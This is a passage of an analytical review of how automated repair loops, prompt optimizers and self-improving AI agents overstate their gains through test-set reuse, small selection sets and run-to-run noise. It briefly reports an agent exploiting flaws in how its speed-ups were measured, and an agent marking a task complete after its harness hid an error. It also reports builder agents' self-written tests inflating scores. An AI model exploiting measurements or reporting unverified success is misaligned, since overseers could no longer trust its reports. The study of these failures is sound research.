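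Averages can also hide bad individual cases. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, re-analysed public records of hyperparameter searches from seven earlier projects. They looked for searches that kept improving the validation score but ended with a model that did worse on new data than one found earlier. In 10% of the runs, the final model was even worse than the first one. Some projects had almost none of the problem, but in two it affected more than half of the runs.

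### Do the reasons for small inflation apply to repair?

The simplest reason is that the test sets are large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting through reuse. Repair loops often use far fewer, since someone has to label the items and read the failures. Schäfer, for example, chose between prompts on 100 items. On RTE, which has about 500 items, picking the best of 30 models added 1.8 points on average without anyone looking at any items. That is more than the half-point calculated earlier for choosing among four prompts on 500 items, because there were more candidates and separately trained models probably differ on more items than reworded prompts do.

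Another reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. On average, pairs agreed in this way on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A test set that happens to be easy for one model will probably be easy for a similar one too, so chance creates less of a gap between their scores. For two equally accurate models on 50,000 images, the typical chance difference in score is about 0.17 percentage points at 85% agreement and 0.28 at 62%.

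Similarity between models also improves the formal guarantee. The union bound adds up each model's chance of a misleading score, so it overcounts the risk when similar models get misleading scores together. With 50,000 images and an average ImageNet accuracy of 75.6%, this bound allows about 257,000 models before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. If the images also divide into easy ones that every model gets right and others on which the models err independently, the number rises to about 100 million.

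Those numbers are for models listed in advance. In a repair loop, similarity helps only if a few models can represent all those the loop might have produced. Mania and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in an automatic search for better network designs, which, like a repair loop, learns from earlier results. Twenty randomly chosen models from that search agreed on 97.5% of images.

A repaired model may be even more similar to its predecessor, but this offers less protection against overfitting than it seems to. Similarity limits how much two models' scores can differ by luck when the differences between the models are unrelated to which items are in the test set. A repair designed from the failures may change the model's answers on exactly those items. The model with the lookup table from the earlier example agrees with the old one on practically every new question, yet it gets 100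 more of the 500 test items right.

The number of possible answers also matters, because with 1,000 classes a failure rules out only one of them. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove that, for an attacker who sees only scores, the number of submissions needed to reach a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, as long as the submissions are few compared with the size of the test set. They also attacked ImageNet, starting from a model with 75.1% accuracy. After 5,200 submissions, a simple version of the attack gained only 0.42 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 images where the model was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points, and choosing only between the model's top two guesses for each of those images raised it to 3.0.

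Even a deliberate attack with thousands of submissions therefore gained only three points. But having many classes protects a test set only by making the right answers hard to infer from scores. It gives no protection against someone who reads failed items together with their correct answers, even if the test has 1,000 classes.

Some explanations concern how people use the scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may pay attention mainly to results that beat the previous best, so most scores don't influence later models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. This is close to the bit counting of Dwork and colleagues. A new learning rate takes very few bits to describe, a prompt with a dozen special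 rules takes more, and describing weights fine-tuned on the failures may require including the failed items themselves.

The experiment of Fregonara and colleagues is especially unlike a repair loop because random search draws each configuration independently and doesn't learn from earlier results. The researchers say that methods that do learn from them, including tuning by hand, could produce larger gaps. Hyperparameters also affect the whole model, so they are poorly suited to correcting one particular answer.

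Kaggle contestants could learn from every score, but their scores were usually inflated by less than a point. Adapting to scores alone may therefore not be the main danger for a team with a large test set. But the contestants had the test questions without the answers. Unlike the language model in Hu and Tang's loops, they never learned which questions they had failed.

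## How much do automated repair loops overstate their gains?

In an automated repair loop, a language model designs the repairs. Some loops choose between repairs using fewer than 20 items. In the most carefully controlled study so far, Hu and Tang found that the final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop reused 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high when it reused 256.

### A pre-registered experiment

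Hu and Tang gave a small language model a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question.", and let the model improve it. Each round went as follows:

1. The model received its current instruction, a description of the task, and four items it had got wrong, with the correct answers.
2. It wrote four new instructions.
3. The loop scored all four on a fixed selection set and compared them with the current instruction.
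4. If the best of the four beat the current instruction, it became the new one. This rule is called greedy acceptance.

The loop ran for 20 rounds and used the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items throughout. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured real progress on 600 held-out items.

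The researchers had already done a smaller exploratory study, so they wrote down their hypotheses and planned tests before starting the main one, and ran every setting eight times with new random draws. These steps guard against researchers misleading themselves in the same way that a loop can mislead them. For example, in three exploratory runs with 16 items, the loop made the small model 5.4 points worse on Banking77. In the eight new runs, the average loss was 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

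In the main study, the four inspected failures came from a pool of 256 items that was separate from the selection set, so a fix that worked only on an inspected item couldn't raise the selection score. The inflation in the table below comes from repeatedly using the same items to choose.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
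| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 64 items, inflation was between 5 and 12 points. The drop in inflation from 16 to 256 items was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not quite significant in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058).

On Banking77, with a set of 16 items, the loop's selection score rose by an average of 12.5 points over the run, while accuracy on new messages fell slightly. On TREC, the loop made real gains with either set size, but it found better instructions with the larger set. The larger set helped much less on GSM8K, where the difference in real gain between the two sizes could be chance.

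One reason for the inflation is that most rewrites were bad. In some additional runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. When good rewrites are this rare, one that does well on 16 items is often a bad one that scored well by chance. The errors also built up over the run. With 16 items, the loop overstated its gain by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the second half.

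### Better starting prompts and other optimizers

A one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement, and most teams would start with something better. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained 37 to 39 real points when it started from the one-sentence instruction for TREC, almost all from the first rewrite. Hu and Tang then restarted the loop from an instruction that one of these runs had produced.

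They also tested two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA rewrites a prompt after analyzing failures from a training set, builds a pool of candidates, and returns the one with the best score on a separate validation set. MIPROv2 first writes a list of candidate instructions, then searches among them using validation scores. Both use the validation set as a selection set. The table compares the gain on that set with the gain on the 600 held-out items.

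| System and starting prompt | Task | Measured, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Measured, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, good prompt | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, good prompt | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, good prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
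| GEPA, good prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These are averages over five runs for the optimizers and eight for the loop. The researchers added four of the eight loop runs after seeing the first four results, so the loop comparison is weaker evidence than the pre-registered one. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the table doesn't contradict them. The problem is treating the optimizer's validation score as a result.

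Starting from a good prompt removed most of the real gain but did little to reduce the overstatement. With 16 items, GEPA overstated its gain on TREC by 20 points when it started from a one-sentence prompt and by 23 points when it started from a good one. About half of the measured gain was real in the first case, and almost none in the second. A gain measured on a small set is therefore less trustworthy once a team has fixed the obvious problems.

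A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but didn't clearly improve its prompts. For the same number of evaluations, a small set lets the optimizer try many more candidates. After 2,250 evaluations on TREC, GEPA had collected 91 programs with 16 validation items and 9 with 256, yet the real gains were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. A small set can be good enough for searching even if its scores are useless for reporting the result. MIPROv2, however, chose from practically the same list of instructions with either set, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC.

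### Stricter acceptance rules and a small audit

An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before keeping a rewrite. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules, and none of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs:

- **A significance test** on the items that each rewrite fixed and broke. With 16 items, hardly any rewrite passed. The loops accepted two rewrites in eight runs with the small model on TREC and one in eight runs with the larger model, and their real gains were 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than under greedy acceptance.
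- **A Bayesian rule** that shrank each measured gain according to how large real gains had been in a pilot study. It ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a standard error of 1.1.
- **Select-then-confirm**, which picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2.

With 16 items, the select-then-confirm loops that split the set in half still ended with final scores 10 to 18 points too high because they reused both halves in every round.

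The stricter rules had done better on single decisions with fresh items, where the Bayesian rule beat greedy acceptance by about 0.8 points per decision. Whole runs may differ because of lock-in, in which a lucky instruction's inflated score already keeps out many later rewrites, even under greedy acceptance. The researchers found patterns that fit this explanation but didn't isolate it from other causes.

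Measuring the final gain separately worked much better. The researchers scored only the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. The table shows how far three estimates were from the real gain across 151 runs with 16 selection items.

| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical error of one estimate |
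|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection score | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Audit with 64 unused items | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Audit with 128 unused items | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

The audit removed the bias, but an error of nearly 6 points is still about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in these runs. An audit of 64 items can expose a false gain of 20 points, but confirming a real gain of three points would take several hundred items.

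A small audit isn't always more accurate than the loop's own score. In 55 runs with 256 selection items, the loop's score was 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-item audit, which was unbiased but noisier. A team with a large selection set needs a large confirmation set to get a more accurate estimate than the loop's score.

### Agents that write their own tests

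Hu and Tang's loops had a test set from the right source, but an AI agent that builds a whole system may also have to write the test. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked language models to build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices and answering questions about customer accounts. Each model interviewed a simulated client, wrote the software, made a small test, and then revised the software, keeping a new version only if it scored higher on that test. The researchers tested the saved versions on tasks held out from the model.

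Across 24 improvement steps in 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the builder's own score rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while the held-out score rose by 3.2. In 6 of the 24 steps, the builder's score went up while the held-out score stayed the same. In one invoice-checking build, the builder measured a gain of 54.9 points, but the held-out score didn't change.

The builder's test score usually moved in the same direction as the other score, doing so in 10 of the 11 steps where both changed. But the tests were small, with a median of 7.5 items, and often too easy. Across all the models, 65% of builds reached a nearly perfect score on their own test, which left almost nothing to guide further improvement.

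Test-set reuse probably doesn't explain all of the 13.7-point gap, because a test that the builder wrote may differ from the held-out one in difficulty, content and scoring. Srivastava and colleagues also compared builds with the self-improvement stage switched on and off, and found no clear effect on the final product for any of three models.

### Gains without any repair

Some apparent repairs are only noise. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, twice on the same 200 maths problems, taking one answer per problem in each run. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. A team that reran only its failures after a repair would have counted those six as successes, even if the repair had done nothing.

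Setting the model to always pick its most likely next word didn't prevent this. Servers process many requests together, which can slightly change the calculations. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 in 200 to 4. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 answers worked better, and only one of the 200 problems then appeared to change.

Noise was even more misleading for a popular measure of new abilities, which counts problems that a model never solved before training and solves at least once afterwards. The untrained model had failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems. In another 128 attempts at each, it solved seven of them once, so 28% of the problems would count as new abilities even though the model had received no training.

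Xu and colleagues then trained the model on its own answers in several ways and compared the results with a pooled baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem by the untrained model. Of 22 problems that the untrained model almost never solved, self-training improved between zero and two. Training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11, so the stricter test could still detect real progress. The training problems were separate from the test problems, so reuse can't explain the false gains, which come from mistaking run-to-run variation for change.

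A self-improving system's results also vary from run to run. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. They ran each experiment three times, and in 17 of 24 comparisons the results varied more with the notes than without them. With the tasks in their usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, one of the two note-taking methods raised the average success rate on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points, which could be chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the rate by 4.5 points. A single successful run may therefore depend on luck or on the order of the tasks, even if nobody has reused a test item.

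### New tasks and new benchmarks

A repair can carry over to new tasks of the same kind and still fail on different ones. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both kinds of task for methods that automatically edit an agent's harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model whose weights stay fixed). Each method tuned the harness on 120 legal tasks. The researchers then tested it on 40 new legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of office and professional work.

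| Method | Gain on the 120 tuning tasks | Gain on 40 new legal tasks | Average gain on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| HarnessX | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | 1.7 | 1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | 1.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI without its safeguards | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| RRSI | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

The four existing methods gained 2.3 points on average on the tuning tasks and 2.0 on new legal tasks, so they overstated their gains on legal work by only about 0.3 points. The harnesses had become better at legal tasks in general, but most of that improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks. Xia and colleagues call this overfitting, though it is closer to distribution shift than to overfitting a particular set of items. With 40 new tasks, however, differences of a point or so could be chance.

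RRSI, the researchers' own method, limits the number of edits in each rewrite, rejects edits that mention specific tasks, and removes parts of the harness that stop helping. It had the smallest gain on the tuning tasks but the largest on the other benchmarks, so choosing a method by its tuning score would have ruled out the one that transferred best. Without the safeguards, the same loop gained three times as much on the tuning tasks and almost nothing on the other benchmarks.

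Even RRSI's gain in programming only partly carried over to another benchmark. Tuning a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash on command-line tasks raised the model's score on those tasks by 14.1 points, but raised its score on a benchmark of software bug fixes by only 2.2.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, give a more direct example of a system fitting individual tasks. They used GEPA and two other optimizers to improve an agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and then added 10 new tasks. GEPA raised the pass rate on the original 12 from 62.5% to 70.8%. On all 22 tasks, the GEPA-optimized agent passed 54.5%, while the starting agent passed 56.8%.

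These percentages come from two attempts per task. GEPA passed two more of the 24 attempts on the original tasks than the original agent did, and one fewer of the 44 on the full set. The figures imply that GEPA passed 7 of the 20 attempts on the ten new tasks, while the original agent passed 10. None of these differences would be convincing by itself.

The prompt is better evidence of overfitting. GEPA had expanded it from 5 lines to 103, and Wang and colleagues found that much of the new text consisted of lessons about particular tasks. Another optimizer, Meta Harness, had made general fixes, such as better detection of when a command has finished. It gained less than GEPA on the original tasks but did much better on the full set, passing 68.2% of the tasks. The optimizer with the best results, RELAI-VCL, belongs to the company where all three researchers work.

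*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far gains from self-improvement transfer, using games in which a program can generate new instances at a chosen difficulty. Across 18 combinations of three self-improvement methods and six games, the agents improved in 16 on new instances of the same difficulty, in 14 on harder instances, and in 9 on a different game that calls for similar skills.

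The agents did worse in 8 of the 18 combinations when they replayed instances they had already seen. If they had mainly memorized answers, replays should have shown the most improvement. The agents mostly learned from a stream of different instances, so they had less chance to fit any one of them than a repair loop scored on the same 16 items 20 times.

### A loop whose gains carried over

The best evidence that an automated loop can make broad, real progress comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Over eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a production agent that engineers had developed over two years.

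In the inner level of the loop, each version of the research agent had access to a public score while it worked on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, designing algorithms for hard puzzles, and improving the software around language models. In the outer level, AIDE² graded the agent's final solutions on private data and kept a rewrite of the agent only if that grade improved. An agent that had only fitted the public scores would not have received a better grade.

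The private grade could still suffer from the winner's curse, because AIDE² used it to choose among 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agent on four outside benchmarks not used in the run. The final version beat the starting version on all four, and matched or beat the engineers' agent on each. One benchmark, which involved improving a weather-forecasting model, was unlike any of the selection tasks.

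The agent also became less likely to exploit flaws in how its work was measured, even though the loop never selected for this. In a separate test, the researchers asked it to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the speed-up carried over to a full program. The share of cases where the agent exploited the measurement fell from 55% to 32%.

These results show that the improvement was real, but not that the grade measured its size correctly. The outside benchmarks use different scales, so gains on them can't be compared directly with the 0.075 gain in the grade. The researchers ran these benchmarks on agents from only one of their three full runs. On two of the four benchmarks, an earlier version of the agent did better than the final one, so the last few rewrites may have been accepted partly by luck, or may have helped on some kinds of task at the expense of others.

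### What separates the cases

The strongest evidence is for the effect of selection set size, because Hu and Tang changed the size while keeping the rest of the loop the same. Increasing the set from 16 to 256 items removed most of the inflation in every setting. But size can't explain how well gains transfer to other kinds of work. All the methods in Xia and colleagues' comparison tuned on the same 120 tasks, and their average results on other benchmarks ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 3.9.

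Task variety probably matters more for transfer. A rewrite that mentions a particular legal document can't help AIDE² train a model or solve a puzzle, so a grade that combines three families of tasks favours general improvements. But AIDE² also differed from the other systems in its models, budget and use of private grades, and none of these studies varied only the mix of tasks.

The effect of reading failures from the selection set is harder to measure. Hu and Tang did this in their exploratory runs, before they moved the failures to a separate pool. In the second half of those runs, the loops overstated their gains by 16.5 points with 16 items, 7.3 with 64 and 2.5 with 256. With the separate pool, the figures were 13.6, 7.2 and 1.7. These differences are within the noise, and the two groups of runs covered somewhat different combinations of models and tasks. Still, if reading those failures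 had added ten points to the overstatement, the increase would probably have been visible.

The effect may have been small because the model saw only four failures at a time and wrote short instructions. GEPA's 103-line prompt for Terminal-Bench had room for much more detail about only 12 tasks, and it filled up with lessons about them.

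## What gains have been reported from diagnosing intermediate outputs?

Some teams record a system's intermediate outputs, such as retrieved passages, reasoning steps and tool calls, and repair the step that went wrong. They do this to find faults that affect many tasks, rather than lessons about particular ones. Reported gains range from about 6 points to more than 60. How much of a gain would carry over to new cases depends partly on whether the researchers had already read the failures on the items used to measure the gain, as they may have in one detailed early study.

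### Finding and replacing the wrong step

The method goes like this:

1. Record what each step of the system produces for each test item.
2. In each failed item, find the earliest step with a wrong output.
3. Replace that output with a correct one, run the remaining steps again, and check whether the final answer is now right.
4. Repair the step whose replacement corrects the most answers.

Suppose a system answers questions about long documents by finding a passage and then writing an answer from it. On 100 questions, it finds the right passage 60 times and answers 48 of those correctly. It also answers 4 of the other 40 correctly, so its score is 52%. In 36 of its 48 failures, it found the wrong passage.

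| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| System as built | 52% |
| A person supplies the right passage every time | 80% |
| A person writes the answers from the passages the system finds | 64% |
| A person does both | 100% |

With the right passage, the system answers correctly 80% of the time, a gain of 28 points. Eight of the 36 failures remain because those questions have a second fault, hidden by the first. Replacing a step is therefore more informative than counting its errors, since the count alone could suggest that better passages would fix all 36.

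The 80% is an upper limit on accuracy with the current answering step, and no real passage finder would reach it. It is useful for deciding which step to improve.

Step-level diagnosis also gives a team more information about each test item than a wrong final answer does, including where the right passage was and what the system chose instead. Those details can help the team find a general fault, but they also make it easier to fit the system to the documents in the test set.

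### Ought's work on scientific papers

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought applied the method to questions about scientific papers. They split a task into steps for a language model, ran it on papers with known answers, and used a program called ICE to view each step's input and output. Then they changed whichever step had failed and repeated the process.

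They started from the method Elicit was using at the time. A small model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question, and a larger one, text-davinci-002, answered from the top paragraph alone.

One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The starting system misclassified 14 of 48 trials. All 14 had used a placebo, and in each case the system had failed to pick the paragraph that stated this most clearly. In ten cases, the paragraph it chose contained no evidence of a placebo.

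The researchers therefore had the model check every paragraph and combine the results, which raised accuracy from 71% to 98%. For the descriptions, they gave the model several relevant paragraphs instead of one. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on the 20 trials that had a placebo.

The traces (records of each step) also helped them see that almost the entire gain came from checking the paragraphs. The new procedure had a second branch, which listed the trial's groups and checked whether any had received a placebo. Whenever this branch found one, it also inferred that participants might have guessed their group, and so answered "unclear".

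A harder task was to report adherence, meaning how well each group of participants had kept to its treatment. The starting system was right for 53% of 135 groups. In 51 of its 64 errors, it reported that the paper didn't mention adherence. All 51 occurred because the passage-selection step chose a paragraph that didn't contain the answer.

When the researchers supplied the right passages, accuracy rose to 77%, or about 33 more correct answers. It would have risen to 90% if passage selection had been the only fault in those 51 cases, so the answering step would probably have failed as well in roughly 18 of them.

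The team repaired both steps. To select passages, it gave the model the question with each paragraph in turn, measured how likely the model was to reply that the excerpt didn't mention the answer, and kept the paragraphs for which that reply was unlikely. The share of relevant paragraphs that the system found rose from 9% to 76%, but accuracy rose only from 53% to 61%, which is 8 of the 24 points that perfect selection would have added. The team then added worked examples with expert-written answers to show the model how much detail to give, and accuracy reached 70%.

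### How strong is the evidence from the medical trials?

The 40-point gain on placebo descriptions is a change from 5 to 13 correct out of 20. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are about 11% to 47% and about 43% to 82%. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger. Reppert and colleagues give a p-value of 0.025, which matches a test that treats the two results as separate trials. A paired comparison could be more convincing. If the new version fixed eight descriptions and broke none, the probability of this under the coin-flip argument would be 1 in 256.

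A much simpler program looked for terms such as "open-label", which indicates that there was no placebo, and then for words such as "placebo". It scored 94% on classification, only two trials short of the final system's 98%. So the 27-point gain on classification reflects the weakness of the starting system more than the value of a complicated repair. Keywords were only 10% accurate for describing placebos, though.

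The starting system was weak on adherence too. Only 56 of the 135 groups had any adherence information in the paper, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, six points more than the starting system, though it would be useless to a reader. The repaired system found much more of the information, wrongly answering "not mentioned" 18 times instead of 51. But it also reported adherence information that wasn't there 12 times instead of 6, and it more often included irrelevant details or answered the wrong question. Overall, it made 24 fewer errors than the starting system.

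It is also unclear whether the researchers designed the repairs without looking at the test failures. They call their test sets held-out, and they mention reading papers in a validation set and using examples from a development set. Yet the numbers of failures they diagnose match the test results exactly:

| Task | Starting accuracy on the test set | Errors this implies | Failures diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
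| Placebo classification | 71% of 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Placebo description | 25% of 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Adherence | 53% of 135 | 64 | 64 |

Someone most likely examined the test failures, but this is an inference from the counts. The researchers may have designed their repairs on the validation and development data and tallied the test failures afterwards for the write-up, in which case the tally would not have inflated the scores.

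They also compared six modified systems on the test set. These scored between 54% and 70% on adherence, averaging 59%, and the headline figure comes from the best one. A score on 135 items has a standard error of about 4 points. If all six systems had been equally good, the best would have beaten the average by about 5 points by chance, or less because they were tested on the same items. The actual lead was 11 points, and the same system also did best on two related tasks, so the winner's curse probably accounts for only a few points of the gain.

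The researchers also corrected errors in the answer key whenever they noticed one during evaluation. If they noticed errors mainly where the system and the key disagreed, the corrections would have raised the scores in the same way as any other selective correction of labels.

### The same repairs on a different subject

The study's cleanest result comes from QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about research papers on natural language processing. Reppert and colleagues developed their methods on the medical trials, then tested them on 100 QASPER questions. They chose other QASPER questions at random as worked examples. The new way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and the worked examples raised it to 69%.

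The confidence intervals for the first and last figures, about 29% to 48% and 59% to 77%, don't overlap. The researchers judged whether each answer meant the same as an expert's, so they may have marked generously, but an automatic measure of word overlap also rose, from 15% to 32%. They tried four versions on these questions, and the best was the one that had already scored highest on the medical trials, so little of the gain can come from picking a version that did well by chance.

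The repairs came from failures on medical papers, so the 31-point gain can't come from fitting particular QASPER questions. The gain was probably this large because the original system read only one paragraph, a basic fault that would hurt it on almost any long document. A team that starts with a better system should expect a smaller gain, just as Hu and Tang's loops produced much smaller real gains when they started from a good prompt.

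### Letting people stand in for each component

Component replacement is older than language-model agents. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues used it on a system that captioned images in three steps. A detector listed words for the objects and activities in the image. A language model turned those words into 500 possible captions without access to the image. A reranker then picked the caption that best matched the image.

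The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of each component on 1,000 images, fed the corrections back into the system, and had workers judge the final captions. The workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed implausible or clumsy captions from the language model's output, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions.

| Component corrected by people | Satisfactory captions |
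|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker, so the experiment could have saved them from working on the wrong component. All the corrections together cost $1,850, probably far less than building better versions of all three components.

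Correcting an intermediate output sometimes made the caption worse. In one image, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model treated a bear with glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. Later components may depend on the usual errors of earlier ones, so a step that looks wrong isn't always worth repairing by itself.

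The 86.9% is a ceiling, like the 80% in the invented example. People had corrected the output for each of those 1,000 images, so the figure doesn't estimate how an improved captioning system would do on new images.

Nushi and colleagues measured how well corrections carry over by using the captions and phrases that workers had rejected as a filter on the whole validation set of 40,504 images. The filter removed 25.0% of the top captions on the inspected images and 16.1% on the whole set. Corrections for clumsy language carried over better (22.9% and 15.2%) than corrections for implausible content (8.0% and 3.0%). Workers highlighted short phrases as clumsy but marked whole captions as implausible, and a short phrase is more likely to appear again.

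The researchers considered this good generalisation, and it is for a filter built from 1,000 images. But a team that measured the filter only on the inspected images would have overestimated its reach by more than half. The percentages count removed captions rather than improved ones, so the effect on quality could be larger or smaller.

### Can software find the decisive step?

Captioning has three fixed steps, but an AI agent may take dozens, and the steps may differ from run to run. The earliest mistake may be harmless because the agent corrects it later, so researchers look for the decisive error, which is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

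*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which several agents worked together to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer, so changing the program would not have helped.

BLADE uses a model to work out which earlier messages each step relied on, then checks whether the step used them faithfully. These findings inform a final judgment, which can still attribute the failure to any step. On 1,228 failed runs from five collections, BLADE found the decisive step in 57.6% of cases, averaged over the collections, compared with 52.0% when the same model was shown the whole run and asked directly.

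The average combines very different results for artificial and natural failures. With Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents, BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of runs where researchers had inserted an error. In a collection of natural failures from agents based on the same system, it found the right step in only 31.0%. Guo and colleagues also found that the logs of 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs contained information that revealed the inserted error, and they removed this information before testing.

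With diagnostic accuracy of around 31%, a repair loop that acted on every diagnosis would often change the wrong step. The change might still make the failed item pass, either by luck or because it suited that particular item. Recent systems look for the same fault in several failures before changing anything, which should reduce this risk.

### Repairing agents from their traces

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, which uses traces to repair an agent's harness while leaving its model unchanged. In one failed run, an agent had to request a payment in a simulated app but left out the other person's email address, which the documentation required. The harness hid the resulting error and reported success, so the agent marked the task as complete.

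The agent's first wrong step was omitting the email address. HarnessFix planned to display such errors and to require evidence that a payment request existed before the agent could finish. This could help with any task in which an action fails silently, whereas a reminder to include the email address would have been a narrower repair.

The system merges diagnoses from different tasks when they have the same cause, then writes a repair for the shared fault. It keeps the repair only if it reduces that fault on a separate validation set without breaking too many tasks that the agent could already do. Chen and colleagues divided each benchmark at random into training, validation and test tasks, and measured the final agent on the test tasks. These are the results with GPT-5 mini, averaged over three runs:

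| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original agent | HarnessFix | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 60 | 43.3% | 61.7% | 56.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 100 | 45.3% | 57.3% | 54.7% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 90 | 36.7% | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified (command-line work) | 34 | 17.6% | 26.5% | 23.5% |

Annotators read some failed test runs to check the quality of the diagnoses, but Chen and colleagues didn't use that information for repairs, so the gains don't have the problem that may affect Ought's medical results. Individual results are still uncertain. The gain on Terminal-Bench, for instance, is about three tasks out of 34. Across all 284 test tasks, HarnessFix completed about 32 more than the original agents, a gain of 11 percentage points.

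Not all of HarnessFix's gain comes from finding the responsible step. Meta-Harness also reads traces but rewrites the harness without a separate diagnosis stage, and it gained about 8 points on the same tasks. The 3-point difference is a better estimate of what HarnessFix's more elaborate procedure adds, though with so few tasks it could partly be chance.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains, in *Trace-to-Architecture*. Their system, T2A, uses a strong model (Claude Opus 5) to compare a weaker agent's failed and successful runs and edit the agent's harness. Before testing an edit, the model writes down which tasks should improve, which should stay solved, and what evidence in the trace would show that the edit took effect. The trace evidence is useful because if a task improves but the agent never used the new instruction, the improvement must have another cause, such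 as run-to-run noise.

The researchers froze the finished harnesses and ran them on test tasks in three simulated settings covering household chores, science experiments and everyday apps. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent's model, the average score rose from 48.7 to 89.4, compared with 76.7 for the best rival method. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the average rose from 7.8 to 69.2. The smaller model often wrote commands in the wrong format, and fixing such a fault can make many failed tasks succeed at once.

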